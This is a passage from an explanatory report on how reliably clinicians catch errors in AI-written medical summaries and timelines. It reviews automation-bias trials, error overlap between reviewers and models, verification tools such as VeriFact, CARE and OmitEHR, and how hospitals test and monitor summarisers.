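The NYU Langone study provides indirect evidence on whether clinicians catch errors in the order of events. Models could then take in only a limited amount of text, so Epic's tool summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and then described what had changed from one day to the next. Small and colleagues say that this process frequently put events in the wrong order. After residents had edited the summaries, hospitalists attributed many of the remaining confabulations to awkward wording and errors of sequence. The residents, who had just read the record, therefore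 left some ordering errors in place, but there is no way to tell how many they corrected. Newer models accept longer inputs and no longer need to summarise in stages.

The wrongly expanded abbreviations may also indicate how often reviewers miss misdated events, since both errors get a detail wrong about something real. If reviewers catch the two at a similar rate, they would miss most dating errors, but that is a guess from a small trial of a different task.

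Privacy rules can make such an experiment harder to run. Carenzo and colleagues used anonymised notes from which the hospital had removed the time stamps, and they say this made it harder for the model to put events in order. To test whether clinicians notice a wrong date, researchers need records that still contain the correct dates.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers have suggested several causes, but the reviewers in these studies usually faced more than one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

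The most direct evidence is on automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

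| Average score | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. If the scores cover all six cases and the error-free advice did no harm, the loss on the three cases with erroneous advice was about twice the overall loss, or 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

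This trial tested advice rather than summaries. Each physician had the correct facts of the case and could judge the advice against them. A faulty summary gets those facts wrong, so the page contains nothing to check it against. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so the gap between its two groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. Even a physician who ignored ChatGPT entirely would have missed that help.

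In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) notes that doctors reading mammograms also became much less accurate when an AI system made incorrect suggestions. He concludes that relying on AI can impair performance, but that the evidence comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Trust in AI also can't easily explain the NYU Langone result, because the residents didn't know which accounts came from a model, although some may have guessed.

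Small and colleagues acknowledge that their time limits may have increased the number of errors the residents left in. Carenzo and colleagues' doctors needed about 10 minutes to evaluate each draft. Neither team gave some reviewers more time than others, so we can't tell from these studies how many more errors a longer check would catch. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each short case and were still misled, which suggests that extra time alone is not enough.

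Fluent prose may also make errors harder to catch. Readers are more careful with a badly written human note, but a model's false sentences are as well written as its true ones. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". The missed abbreviations fit this explanation, since a wrong expansion reads smoothly. But many of the unsupported additions presumably read smoothly too, and clinicians removed most of those. Testing the explanation would require putting the same error into polished and clumsy versions of the same summary, which none of the studies here did.

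Biro and colleagues attribute some of the misses in their experiment to errors being rare, because people who keep finding nothing wrong tend to look less carefully. Their explanation is reasonable, but 22% of their drafts had errors, as did half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, so physicians evidently miss errors even when they aren't rare. If rarity does make reviewers less careful, catch rates could be lower still in a hospital where one summary in a hundred has a serious error.

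A reviewer may also know nothing about the patient beyond what is in the record. In Carenzo and colleagues' study, in 9 of 37 cases during development and 3 of 9 in the final test, doctors evaluating the drafts said they needed to consult the treating team because the notes lacked enough information. Carenzo and colleagues cite earlier research in which 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the hospital's electronic record, including up to 11% from the doctor's memory. A reviewer who has never met the patient can't get those facts from the notes.

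The clinicians in the children's emergency department probably knew their patients, and they caught most of the invented statements. But they did poorly on abbreviations, which suggests that knowing the patient helps more with some errors than with others.

All of these studies observed reviewers at one point in time, and reviewers' skills may change with long use of AI. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. Subramanian and Rosner worry that clinicians who use AI summaries may start to imitate the software's patterns, including its errors.

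### When the reviewer and the software fail on the same cases

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that a second reader makes care safer only if they make errors on different cases from the first. People often think of the clinician who checks an AI summary as a second reader, like the second radiologist who looks at a mammogram. The paper is about diagnosis, where a clinician and a model both judge the same patient, and it illustrates its argument with 1,000 invented cases.

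| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). A hospital that knew only these error rates, and assumed the errors were unrelated, would expect both to be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. In the example, both are wrong in 15 cases, about twice as many.

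The overlap could be much larger at the same accuracy rates. If the clinician also got all 75 of the model's error cases wrong, she would catch none of the errors, even though she was right about more than 90% of patients.

Clinicians and models have different strengths, which should help clinicians catch errors. Fatigue doesn't affect a model reading hundreds of notes, and a doctor can tell that a summary is wrong when it lists an amputation the patient never had. But both can also make the same mistake. If copied text causes a model to give the wrong year for an old illness, a reviewer who follows the source link will find a recent note that seems to confirm the date. An ambiguous abbreviation can mislead both in the same way. If an operation is recorded only in another hospital's files, both will miss it.

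Amoei and colleagues draw a warning from software engineering. In a 1986 experiment, researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A 1985 theoretical paper had explained that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail. Similarly, in mammography, the cancers that radiologists find difficult are often difficult for AI too. However, a comparison on 2,133 written cases found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another.

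A reader can also lose independence by seeing another reader's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. For a chart summary, that would mean reading the record before the summary.

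Their framework is conceptual, and they know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own clinicians and cases. The argument still matters for summaries because a reviewer's catch rate depends on how well she spots the particular errors the software makes, rather than on her general skill.

### From a catch rate to the errors left

A simple formula connects the catch rate to what ends up in front of the next reader:

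errors left = errors present × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a hypothetical hospital's software writes 1,000 summaries a month containing 500 errors in total, and clinicians catch 60% of them. That leaves 200 errors uncaught (500 × 0.4). The hospital then buys a better model that makes only 250 errors a month. If clinicians come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors, 200 still go uncaught (250 × 0.8), and patients are no safer than before.

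The formula counts every error equally, so a hospital should apply it separately to errors that could cause serious harm. It also leaves out errors that the reviewer introduces, such as deleting useful details, which the Korean physicians seem to have done.

The CliniCIRCA timelines and Biro and colleagues' study involved different kinds of errors, so their results can't be combined in the formula. The CliniCIRCA timelines had about 12 errors each, mostly wrong dates and time labels, many of them harmless. Biro and colleagues' physicians missed about two thirds of the errors in their study, but those were bad medical advice and a misspelled drug. The physicians might have caught far more or far fewer wrong dates, so an estimate of eight missed errors per timeline would be meaningless.

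| Study | What clinicians checked | What they had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues | Hospital courses | Ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record | More false statements left in the model's accounts; no catch rate |
| Children's emergency department trial | Discharge documents | Probably their own memory of the visit | Caught 82% of unsupported additions and 27% of wrong abbreviations |
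| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | The patient's message and medical knowledge | Caught about a third of faulty drafts |
| Trial of flawed advice | Diagnostic suggestions | A complete written case | Lower diagnostic accuracy; no catch rate |
| Imperial College London | Discharge summaries | The hospital record | Approved 92% of drafts; no catch rate |

Averaging the catch rates in the table would not help either. In the emergency department trial, the same clinicians working on the same documents had catch rates for invented facts and misstated facts that differed by a factor of three. A hospital would need the rate for the type of error its software mostly makes.

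Neither rate covers omissions, the most common fault in most studies of prose summaries. In a test of software aids, reviewers working without them found about half of the omissions, but they knew they were taking part in a test. A GP reading a timeline between appointments may not be looking for omissions.

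## Software that points the reviewer to likely errors

After the study in which residents left false statements in edited hospital courses, NYU Langone changed its software so that every fact in a summary links to the note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Source links are the simplest aid for a reviewer. More complex tools compare the summary with the record and flag sentences that may be false or passages in the record that the summary may have missed.

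### Source links

A source link saves the reviewer from searching for the right passage. In the invented case of Mr Hall, a link takes the GP straight from the entry on diverticular disease to the colonoscopy report that contradicts it.

A link shows which passage the software matched to a statement, but the reviewer still has to open the link and read the passage, because it may not support the statement. A reviewer who sees a link beside every sentence may assume that every sentence is supported. NYU Langone planned a randomised trial in which only some clinicians would have the summary tool. The trial could show whether the tool improves notes or saves time, but not how much the links contribute.

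A fact omitted from the summary has no sentence there to carry a link to its source. Nothing in Mr Hall's timeline leads to the note about ibuprofen, for example. A reader may still find an omitted fact by luck while checking another entry. The entry about restarting apixaban could link to the discharge letter, where she would read in the same sentence that the hospital stopped the drug three days later, or to the colonoscopy report, which predates the bleeding and contains only the instruction to restart it.

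### Checking every statement automatically

Following every link takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison between the summary and the patient's notes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a summary into statements with one claim each. It splits the notes in the same way and stores each fact with the date, time and type of the note. For each statement in the summary, the system retrieves the most relevant facts from the notes. An LLM then decides whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it, and gives a reason.

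One AI-written hospital course in the study attributed a man's intubation to worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes showing that staff had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards, and labelled the statement "not supported". This kind of error is easy to miss because the man did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on accounts of 100 patients' hospital courses, some written by clinicians and some by a model. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements in these accounts. VeriFact matched the final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. However, a single clinician would also match the final labels more often than she would match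 another clinician, because those labels came from a majority vote with adjudication, which removes individual errors.

Overall agreement is also high partly because many statements are plainly true. When at least one clinician called a claim from an AI-written summary unsupported, the clinicians agreed with one another only 34% of the time. Software can't reliably match clinicians' judgments about errors when the clinicians disagree.

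The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 30 statements in the hospital course with the intubation error. This is a strong argument for automation, but VeriFact checks only the statements in the summary, so it can't find omissions.

### Asking a model what is missing

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that asking an LLM judge whether anything has been left out hardly works. They tested this on notes of simulated consultations, which the judge compared with transcripts, rather than on summaries of records. They did the study at Composo and build commercial evaluation software, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that a better design exists. They have released the test notes, prompts and judgements, but not the notes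 by commercial scribes that they also used, so others can check most of their results.

The main test used 495 pairs of notes, identical except for one error in one of the notes. In 293 pairs, the researchers had removed a fact from that note, and in 202 they had added or altered one. Eight versions of the judge scored both notes in each pair. They gave the faulty note the lower score 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

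The eight versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Neither these choices nor automatic rewriting of the prompt made the judge usable on a single note, which is how a hospital would use it. One version flagged 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the complete ones.

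Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the note contains a phrase the judge can look up. When a note includes a drug that nobody mentioned, the judge can search the transcript for that drug, but when a note omits an allergy, it has no such phrase to search for.

They address this by having the software list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. One version does this in a series of separate steps, which also grade each fact for importance and flag the note if a critical fact is missing. The other uses a single prompt that tells the model to make the list and work through it, with enough computing time to do so.

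| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Scoring judge, eight votes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions, though it flagged 59% of critical omissions. The method with separate steps flagged 40% of critical omissions and costs about ten times as much ($0.45 a note against $0.046), but it identifies the missing fact. A reviewer can deal with "check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" far more quickly than with a low score for the whole note.

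The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its success on a smaller set of pairs rose from 57% to 63%. One missing fact among nearly forty barely changes an overall score. Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each fact raised its success to 79%.

Both methods missed most deletions when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example if someone had deleted a finding from the examination section but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it. Of 57 such notes, the method with separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The method with separate steps was also worse than ordinary judges at noticing added or altered facts, so a hospital would need another check for those.

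False alarms rose sharply on real output from three commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 44% of notes in which reviewers had found no error, and the separate steps flagged 22%. Some of those notes probably had omissions that the reviewers had missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for the commercial notes, it flagged 32% of the notes with omissions and 5% of the others. A hospital would have to set such thresholds using its own documents.

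Listing the facts in a health record is harder than listing those in a transcript because the record is much longer and contains repeated text and conflicting notes. CARE and OmitEHR, the two tools for finding omissions in record summaries, instead treat each sentence of the record as a possible omission and check whether the summary covers it.

### How CARE decides what to flag

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe software that marks possible hallucinations in the summary in red and possible omissions in the record in blue. The software leaves the summary itself unchanged.

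GPT-5-mini first rates each sentence of the summary as supported by the record (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). It does this five times per sentence, and the average is the support score. It then rates each sentence of the record for importance (whether it belongs in a summary) and coverage (whether the summary already includes it).

Suppose a record contains the sentence "Blood cultures grew *Staphylococcus aureus*", and the summary mentions only "an infection". Three of the sentence's five importance ratings are "essential" and two are "relevant", so its importance score is 0.8. Four of its coverage ratings are "partial" and one is "omitted", so its coverage score is 0.4.

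The software then applies three thresholds:

flag a summary sentence if support ≤ support threshold

show a record sentence if importance ≥ importance threshold and 1 − coverage ≥ gap threshold

For hospital courses, the three thresholds were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05. The sentence about blood cultures passes both tests for record sentences (0.8 is above 0.30, and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 is above 0.05), so the reviewer sees it in blue. The gap threshold of 0.05 is so low that the software hides an important sentence only if it is rated fully covered all five times.

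The thresholds come from a calibration step. The hospital first decides how much risk it will accept, and Bedi and colleagues mostly used 15%. A stronger model, GPT-5, labels the hallucinations and omissions in a set of sample documents, using a summary by a human author as a guide to what matters. The software can then measure how many of those omissions any pair of thresholds would miss in each document:

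omission loss = true omissions not shown ÷ all true omissions

If a summary has 20 omissions and the software shows 17 of them, it misses 3, so the loss is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. The loss is 0 if the summary has no omissions.

The software tries pairs of importance and gap thresholds in a fixed order, from the pair that shows the whole record to stricter ones. For each pair, it runs a statistical test to check whether the sample is good evidence that the average loss is no more than 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails, then chooses the passing pair that gives the reviewer the fewest sentences to read.

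The two thresholds need to be tested together. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added a coverage test, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the type of document, because the coverage test hid true omissions that the researchers had assumed the reviewer would see.

### What the guarantee covers

For omissions, CARE guarantees with 95% confidence that the average loss across documents is at or below the chosen level. For hallucinations, it guarantees that the average chance of a summary containing any unflagged false sentence is no higher than the chosen level. In tests on five kinds of document, the average results met both targets.

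These are averages, so an individual patient's summary can be much worse. A missing blood thinner and a missing minor symptom count equally in them. They also apply only to documents like those in the calibration sample. When the researchers calibrated the hallucination threshold on shorter hospital stays and used it on longer ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged false sentence, above the 15% target.

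The guarantee also depends on how GPT-5 labels errors. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents, and CARE had flagged 73 of the 83 false sentences they identified between them (88%). The results for omissions were less consistent. In the consultation notes, the loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. These figures are rough because there were only 15 such notes, but a hospital whose reviewers judge omissions as the second clinician did might not get the level of protection it chose. Bedi and colleagues suggest calibrating on clinicians' labels instead, which the method allows.

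A hospital needs at least 19 labelled documents for the 15% target. With fewer, the statistical test can never pass, so the software shows the entire record. The list of sentences to read gets shorter as the hospital labels more documents, mostly over the first 50 to 100.

### The burden on long records

The amount a reviewer has to read depends heavily on the type of document.

| Source document | Sentences in source | Sentences shown as possible omissions | Summaries with at least one omission not shown |
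|---|---|---|---|
| Findings of a chest X-ray report | 8 | 2 (26%) | 3% |
| Transcript of a consultation | 52 | 15 (29%) | 12% |
| Discharge note without its hospital course | 115 | 71 (62%) | 63% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 236 (66%) | 94% |

For a hospital stay with about 25 notes, the reviewer would have to read two thirds of the sentences and would still almost never see all the omissions. She might prefer to read the notes in full. About 19% of the sentences shown repeat something already on the list, so hiding duplicates would help, but she would still have about 190 sentences to read.

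The software shows so many sentences mainly because the model's scores don't separate omissions clearly enough from everything else in a long record. The strict guarantee matters less. With a plain cut-off of 0.5 for both scores and no calibration, the software still showed 59 of the 115 sentences in an average discharge note, and it missed more omissions. Omissions would presumably be even harder to separate in a health record that covers decades.

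The red flags are more practical because their number depends mainly on the summary's length. For the same long hospital stays, CARE flagged an average of eight sentences, or 23% of the summary.

### Three clinicians with and without flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether the flags help clinicians. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, a mix of consultation notes and hospital courses, for 75 reviews in total. Documents were randomly shown with flags (37 reviews) or without them (38). The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

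| Average per review | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Time | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The 60.3% is the closest figure to a catch rate for clinicians using the tool. It is ten percentage points higher than the rate without flags, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). All three clinicians found more omissions with flags, by one to 13 percentage points. Without flags, they found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions.

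The 79.0% includes the 56.7% of omissions that the software flagged on screen, even if the clinician ignored them, and another 22.3% that only the clinicians found. It therefore measures how many omissions a reviewer had a chance to notice, not how many of the missing facts she added to the summary.

Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags, according to GPT-5's relabelling of 70 edited summaries. No clinician scored the final summaries, but if GPT-5's labels are right, the flags drew attention to more missing facts without making the summaries more complete. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, which may have reduced the flags' effect.

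The software flagged an average of 25 possible omissions per review, and fewer than one in five matched an omission in GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own highlights matched those labels even less often. Yet the clinicians highlighted about half of the flagged sentences, so they considered many more of the flags worthwhile than were omissions according to GPT-5's labels. All the percentages in this study depend on who decides which facts are important.

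The three clinicians also co-authored the paper. The flags came from an earlier version of the software, so the results don't describe the thresholds in the published system. A larger trial with outside clinicians could easily give different figures.

### OmitEHR and the evidence in old summaries

CARE uses a language model to identify important facts. Lin and colleagues, including two of CARE's developers, built OmitEHR to learn which facts are important from clinicians' past summaries instead. If doctors have consistently mentioned positive blood cultures and left out routine mouth care, a model can learn to rank the cultures as more important.

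Researchers took the notes from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one American hospital, which contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's written hospital course and labelled it as stated there, indirectly related to something there, or unrelated. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict from the notes alone which sentences would relate in some way to the clinician's account.

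To check a new summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. A language model compares each of these with the summary and flags any that are unrelated to it as possible omissions. Because the model reads only 100 sentences however long the record is, a check takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents, while CARE costs an estimated 87 cents for a long hospital stay.

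In the blinded review of 25 hospital courses, at least one of the two clinicians confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, and both confirmed 71. They also judged 250 candidates from a system that used GPT-5-mini to rate importance, much as CARE does. At least one clinician confirmed 83 of those, and both confirmed 17. The two systems did about equally well on their single top candidate, so OmitEHR's advantage appeared only further down the list.

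Clinicians rejected flagged items mainly because they considered them unimportant. A list in which more than half the items are accepted by at least one of two doctors is still short enough to use before signing a discharge summary. CARE's list for a hospital course is about seven times as long.

Nobody knows how much the short list misses, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each admission to find out. A separate test on 750 admissions gives reason to expect gaps. The top 100 sentences included only about half of those connected with the clinician's own summary. Many of the others may have repeated the same facts, but a fact that appears only outside the top 100 can't become a candidate.

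OmitEHR may also repeat omissions in the doctors' summaries it learns from. If doctors at one hospital usually forget a certain kind of fact, the tool would rank it low and leave it off the list of possible omissions. The tool also learns what belongs in a hospital course, which may be a poor guide to what a GP needs in a timeline covering twenty years.

### Whether flags narrow the search

A reviewer who sees five flagged sentences may check those five and skip the rest. If so, reviewers would catch more of the errors that the software flags and fewer of the errors it misses.

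CARE's reader study offers some evidence that flags don't keep clinicians from looking for errors elsewhere. The software left 43.3% of the omissions unflagged, and clinicians found about 52% of those (22.3 ÷ 43.3), close to the 50.4% of omissions they found without flags. The flags could still have reduced their searching if the omissions the software missed were easier for people to find.

However, these reviewers were unusual. They knew the tool's limits because they had helped create it, they had been told to look for omissions, and so many flags were questionable that the reviewers had little reason to trust them. A doctor who has used a more accurate tool for a year may search less than they did.

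The clinicians in CARE's study also made limited use of the flags. By the same arithmetic, they highlighted about two thirds of the true omissions that the software had flagged (38.0 ÷ 56.7 = 0.67). They may have seen no need to mark a sentence that was already blue, or they may have disagreed that it mattered. They edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that were flagged and 58% of those that weren't, so the flags apparently didn't limit their attention to flagged sentences or direct it very well.

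A summary with no flags could be riskier than one with many, because a reader may assume it has no errors. About one in eight of the AI-written hospital courses in CARE's tests contained an unflagged false sentence. A hospital could reduce this risk by having reviewers search for errors before seeing the flags, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for diagnostic advice. This would keep the flags from influencing the reviewer's search but make them less convenient, and none of the studies here tried it.

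### Which tools notice a wrong date

None of these tools has a separate catch rate for wrong dates, so their value for checking timelines is uncertain, though the way they work gives some indication of it.

Source links help if the reader compares the date in the timeline with the linked passage. This comparison would probably expose the wrong date for Mr Hall's stroke, but not a wrong date that seems to be confirmed by text copied forward from earlier notes.

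VeriFact's judge is given the time each note was written, which it can use to detect statements with the wrong timing. This should work best for events during a hospital stay, because doctors and nurses write notes within hours of them. The time stamp is less useful for a 1998 operation first mentioned in a 2026 letter, because it shows only when the letter was written. The 92.7% agreement covers statements of every kind, so it doesn't show how well VeriFact did on dates.

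CARE can flag a wrong date only if its judge treats the date as a contradiction of the record. The general instructions used for its main results don't mention dates. An alternative set for discharge summaries lists "wrong timing" as an error, but the equivalent set for hospital courses doesn't. A hospital that wants to use the tool on timelines should add date errors to the instructions and test whether that helps. It may not help much, since the LLM judge in the CliniCIRCA study was asked to assess dates and still accepted nearly all the home medicines that had been assigned a false exact date.

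OmitEHR is likely to miss wrong dates because it shows the reviewer a sentence from the record as an omission only if the sentence is unrelated to the summary. Its instructions class a sentence that differs from the summary only in timing as "indirectly related". If the record contains "had a stroke in 2011" and the summary dates the stroke to 2026, the reviewer would probably not be shown the correct sentence.

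The judges in Fox and colleagues' study were good at detecting altered facts, which might include dates. But a consultation transcript is short and usually contains one version of each event. In a long record, the judge also has to choose between the dates of the event, the note and the result.

A simpler program might do better than any of these on certain dating errors. It could flag each timeline entry whose date doesn't appear in the linked passage, since the timeline software must have worked out or assumed that date. In Mr Hall's timeline, this rule would flag the two misdated entries, the stroke and the biopsy, and four correct ones that took their date from the top of the document. It would miss a wrong date that a doctor had typed into the note. None of the studies here tested such a rule. On a short timeline like this one, a reviewer could open the passages for all six flagged entries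 in a few minutes.

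## How a hospital tests and monitors the check

A hospital that has bought source links or error flags still has to find out whether its clinicians catch the errors its software makes. Published catch rates are a poor guide because they come from other tools, documents and reviewers. Suppliers often have no plan to check this either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, had a plan for monitoring after launch. Hospitals with large technical teams are unsure too. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2025 talk about a tool that over 4,000 Stanford clinicians had started to use, Keyes said he couldn't claim that anyone, including his team, had definitively worked out how to tell whether a model's text stays reliable.

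To measure what share of errors clinicians catch, a hospital needs to audit signed summaries or run an exercise with planted errors, because tests before launch usually assess only the AI-generated drafts.

### Testing on local records before launch

A hospital can test a summariser on past patients' records without putting their care at risk. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Stanford's summariser, MedAgentBrief, before Stanford tried it on a ward. The test used the notes of 30 randomly chosen patients who had spent 2 to 14 days in hospital. Senior physicians read each patient's original discharge summary and picked three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten language models then voted on whether each draft contained that patient's three facts. GPT-4o's drafts included 48%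 of the 90 facts when it wrote the summary in one step, and 65% when it followed MedAgentBrief's sequence of drafting, refining and checking.

The models' votes matched the majority verdict of seven physicians at least as well as a single physician's did, so once physicians have listed the facts, a hospital can rerun the test without asking them to read every new draft. But the test can't detect the omission of a fact that nobody listed. The physicians took their lists from the original discharge summaries, so they probably left out any fact that the doctor who wrote the summary forgot.

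The choice of records also affects what a test can show. Carenzo and colleagues had clinicians select 52 hospital stays that varied in specialty, complexity and length. A varied set helps expose faults, but a hospital needs a random sample to estimate how common they are. Even a random sample represents only the group of patients it was drawn from. The 100 stays in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* all lasted three to six days, so the results may not hold for a patient who stays a month.

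Small tests can easily give false comfort. If a share *p* of all summaries contain a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries contain none is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The shortcut 3/*n* works well for 30 or more summaries. It is a little too high for very small samples, so the table uses the full formula for those.

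| Summaries checked, with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Carenzo and colleagues kept nine of their 52 stays for the final test. Even if all nine summaries had been perfect, more than a quarter of all summaries could still have contained a serious error. This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss nothing.

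Duke University's health system asks for more evidence as more people use a tool. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, software built at Duke that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Clinicians can save and reuse an instruction, such as one for summarising an admission.

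| Who may use the saved instruction | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| Its author | The author checks every answer |
| About 1–5 people | Over 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least 5 patients |
| About 6–20 people | At least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety, and teaching material |
| Everyone eligible | Central approval, with continuing automated checks |

By early August 2026, two of the 752 saved instructions had full approval. Five patients or thirty runs are too few to show that an instruction is safe, but they can expose an obvious fault while few people rely on the instruction. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and say that nobody has independently validated them.

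The same arithmetic applies to Scout. In an earlier trial, a manual review of 187 of its claims found no fabricated content, but the true fabrication rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.6% per claim. At that rate, about 27% of summaries with 20 claims would contain at least one fabrication.

Duke's testing found one dangerous fault. In April 2026, clinicians trying out a discharge summary instruction noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. For example, a model might read "two 5 mg tablets, 10 mg in total" as 20 mg. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake, so a hospital that left testing to technicians, or to an LLM judge alone, might have missed it. Duke changed the instruction so that the model copied medicines word for word and did no dose calculations, and later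 applied the same rule for all of Scout's users. No wrong dose reached a patient's record.

### A limited pilot at Stanford

In a pilot, a small group of clinicians uses the tool with current patients. Stanford ran a ten-week pilot, from 1 August to 11 October 2025, on a 24-bed ward staffed by 11 hospitalists. *MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, reports that the software drafted a new hospital course at midnight on each night of a patient's stay and emailed it to the physicians with a feedback form. It produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used its text, with edits, in 219 of the final discharge summaries (57%).

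Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. These counts include only the errors that physicians noticed. If a physician overlooked a missing diagnosis, the feedback form looked the same as it would for a complete draft.

The omissions physicians reported included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about a diagnosis. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's statement that these omissions "were identifiable during physician review". This is true but circular, because the omissions were found through physicians' reviews, and any that physicians couldn't identify would not have been in the data.

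Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but on only 12 of the 165 they left out of the final summary (7%). If they rejected some drafts for poor quality, the study collected little feedback on the worst ones.

The form also asked how much harm each draft could do if nobody edited it.

| Physician's rating | Drafts |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Mild harm, unlikely | 9 |
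| Mild harm, likely | 1 |
| Mild harm, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate harm, likely | 1 |

Stanford's news story, *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, gives the number of drafts with potential for mild harm as 21. That can't be right, because the ratings would then add up to 110 for only 100 drafts. Physicians reported no potential for severe harm in any of the 100, but with a sample that size, a rate of up to 3% is still plausible, or about 11 of the 384 discharges. The true limit could be higher because physicians chose which drafts to comment on.

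The draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators reviewed the case immediately and decided it posed no risk. They may well be right, but a GP who thought the tablets were the end of the treatment might have stopped them too soon. A hospital should have a second person review serious ratings, as Stanford did. It should also recheck a sample of the "no harm" ratings, since a physician who misses an error will rate the draft as harmless.

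The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout is 1.33, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Only ten physicians completed both surveys, two had higher scores afterwards, and there was no comparison ward, so something other than the software may explain the change. Even a real fall in burnout would not show that physicians were checking well, because skipping the check would also make their work less tiring.

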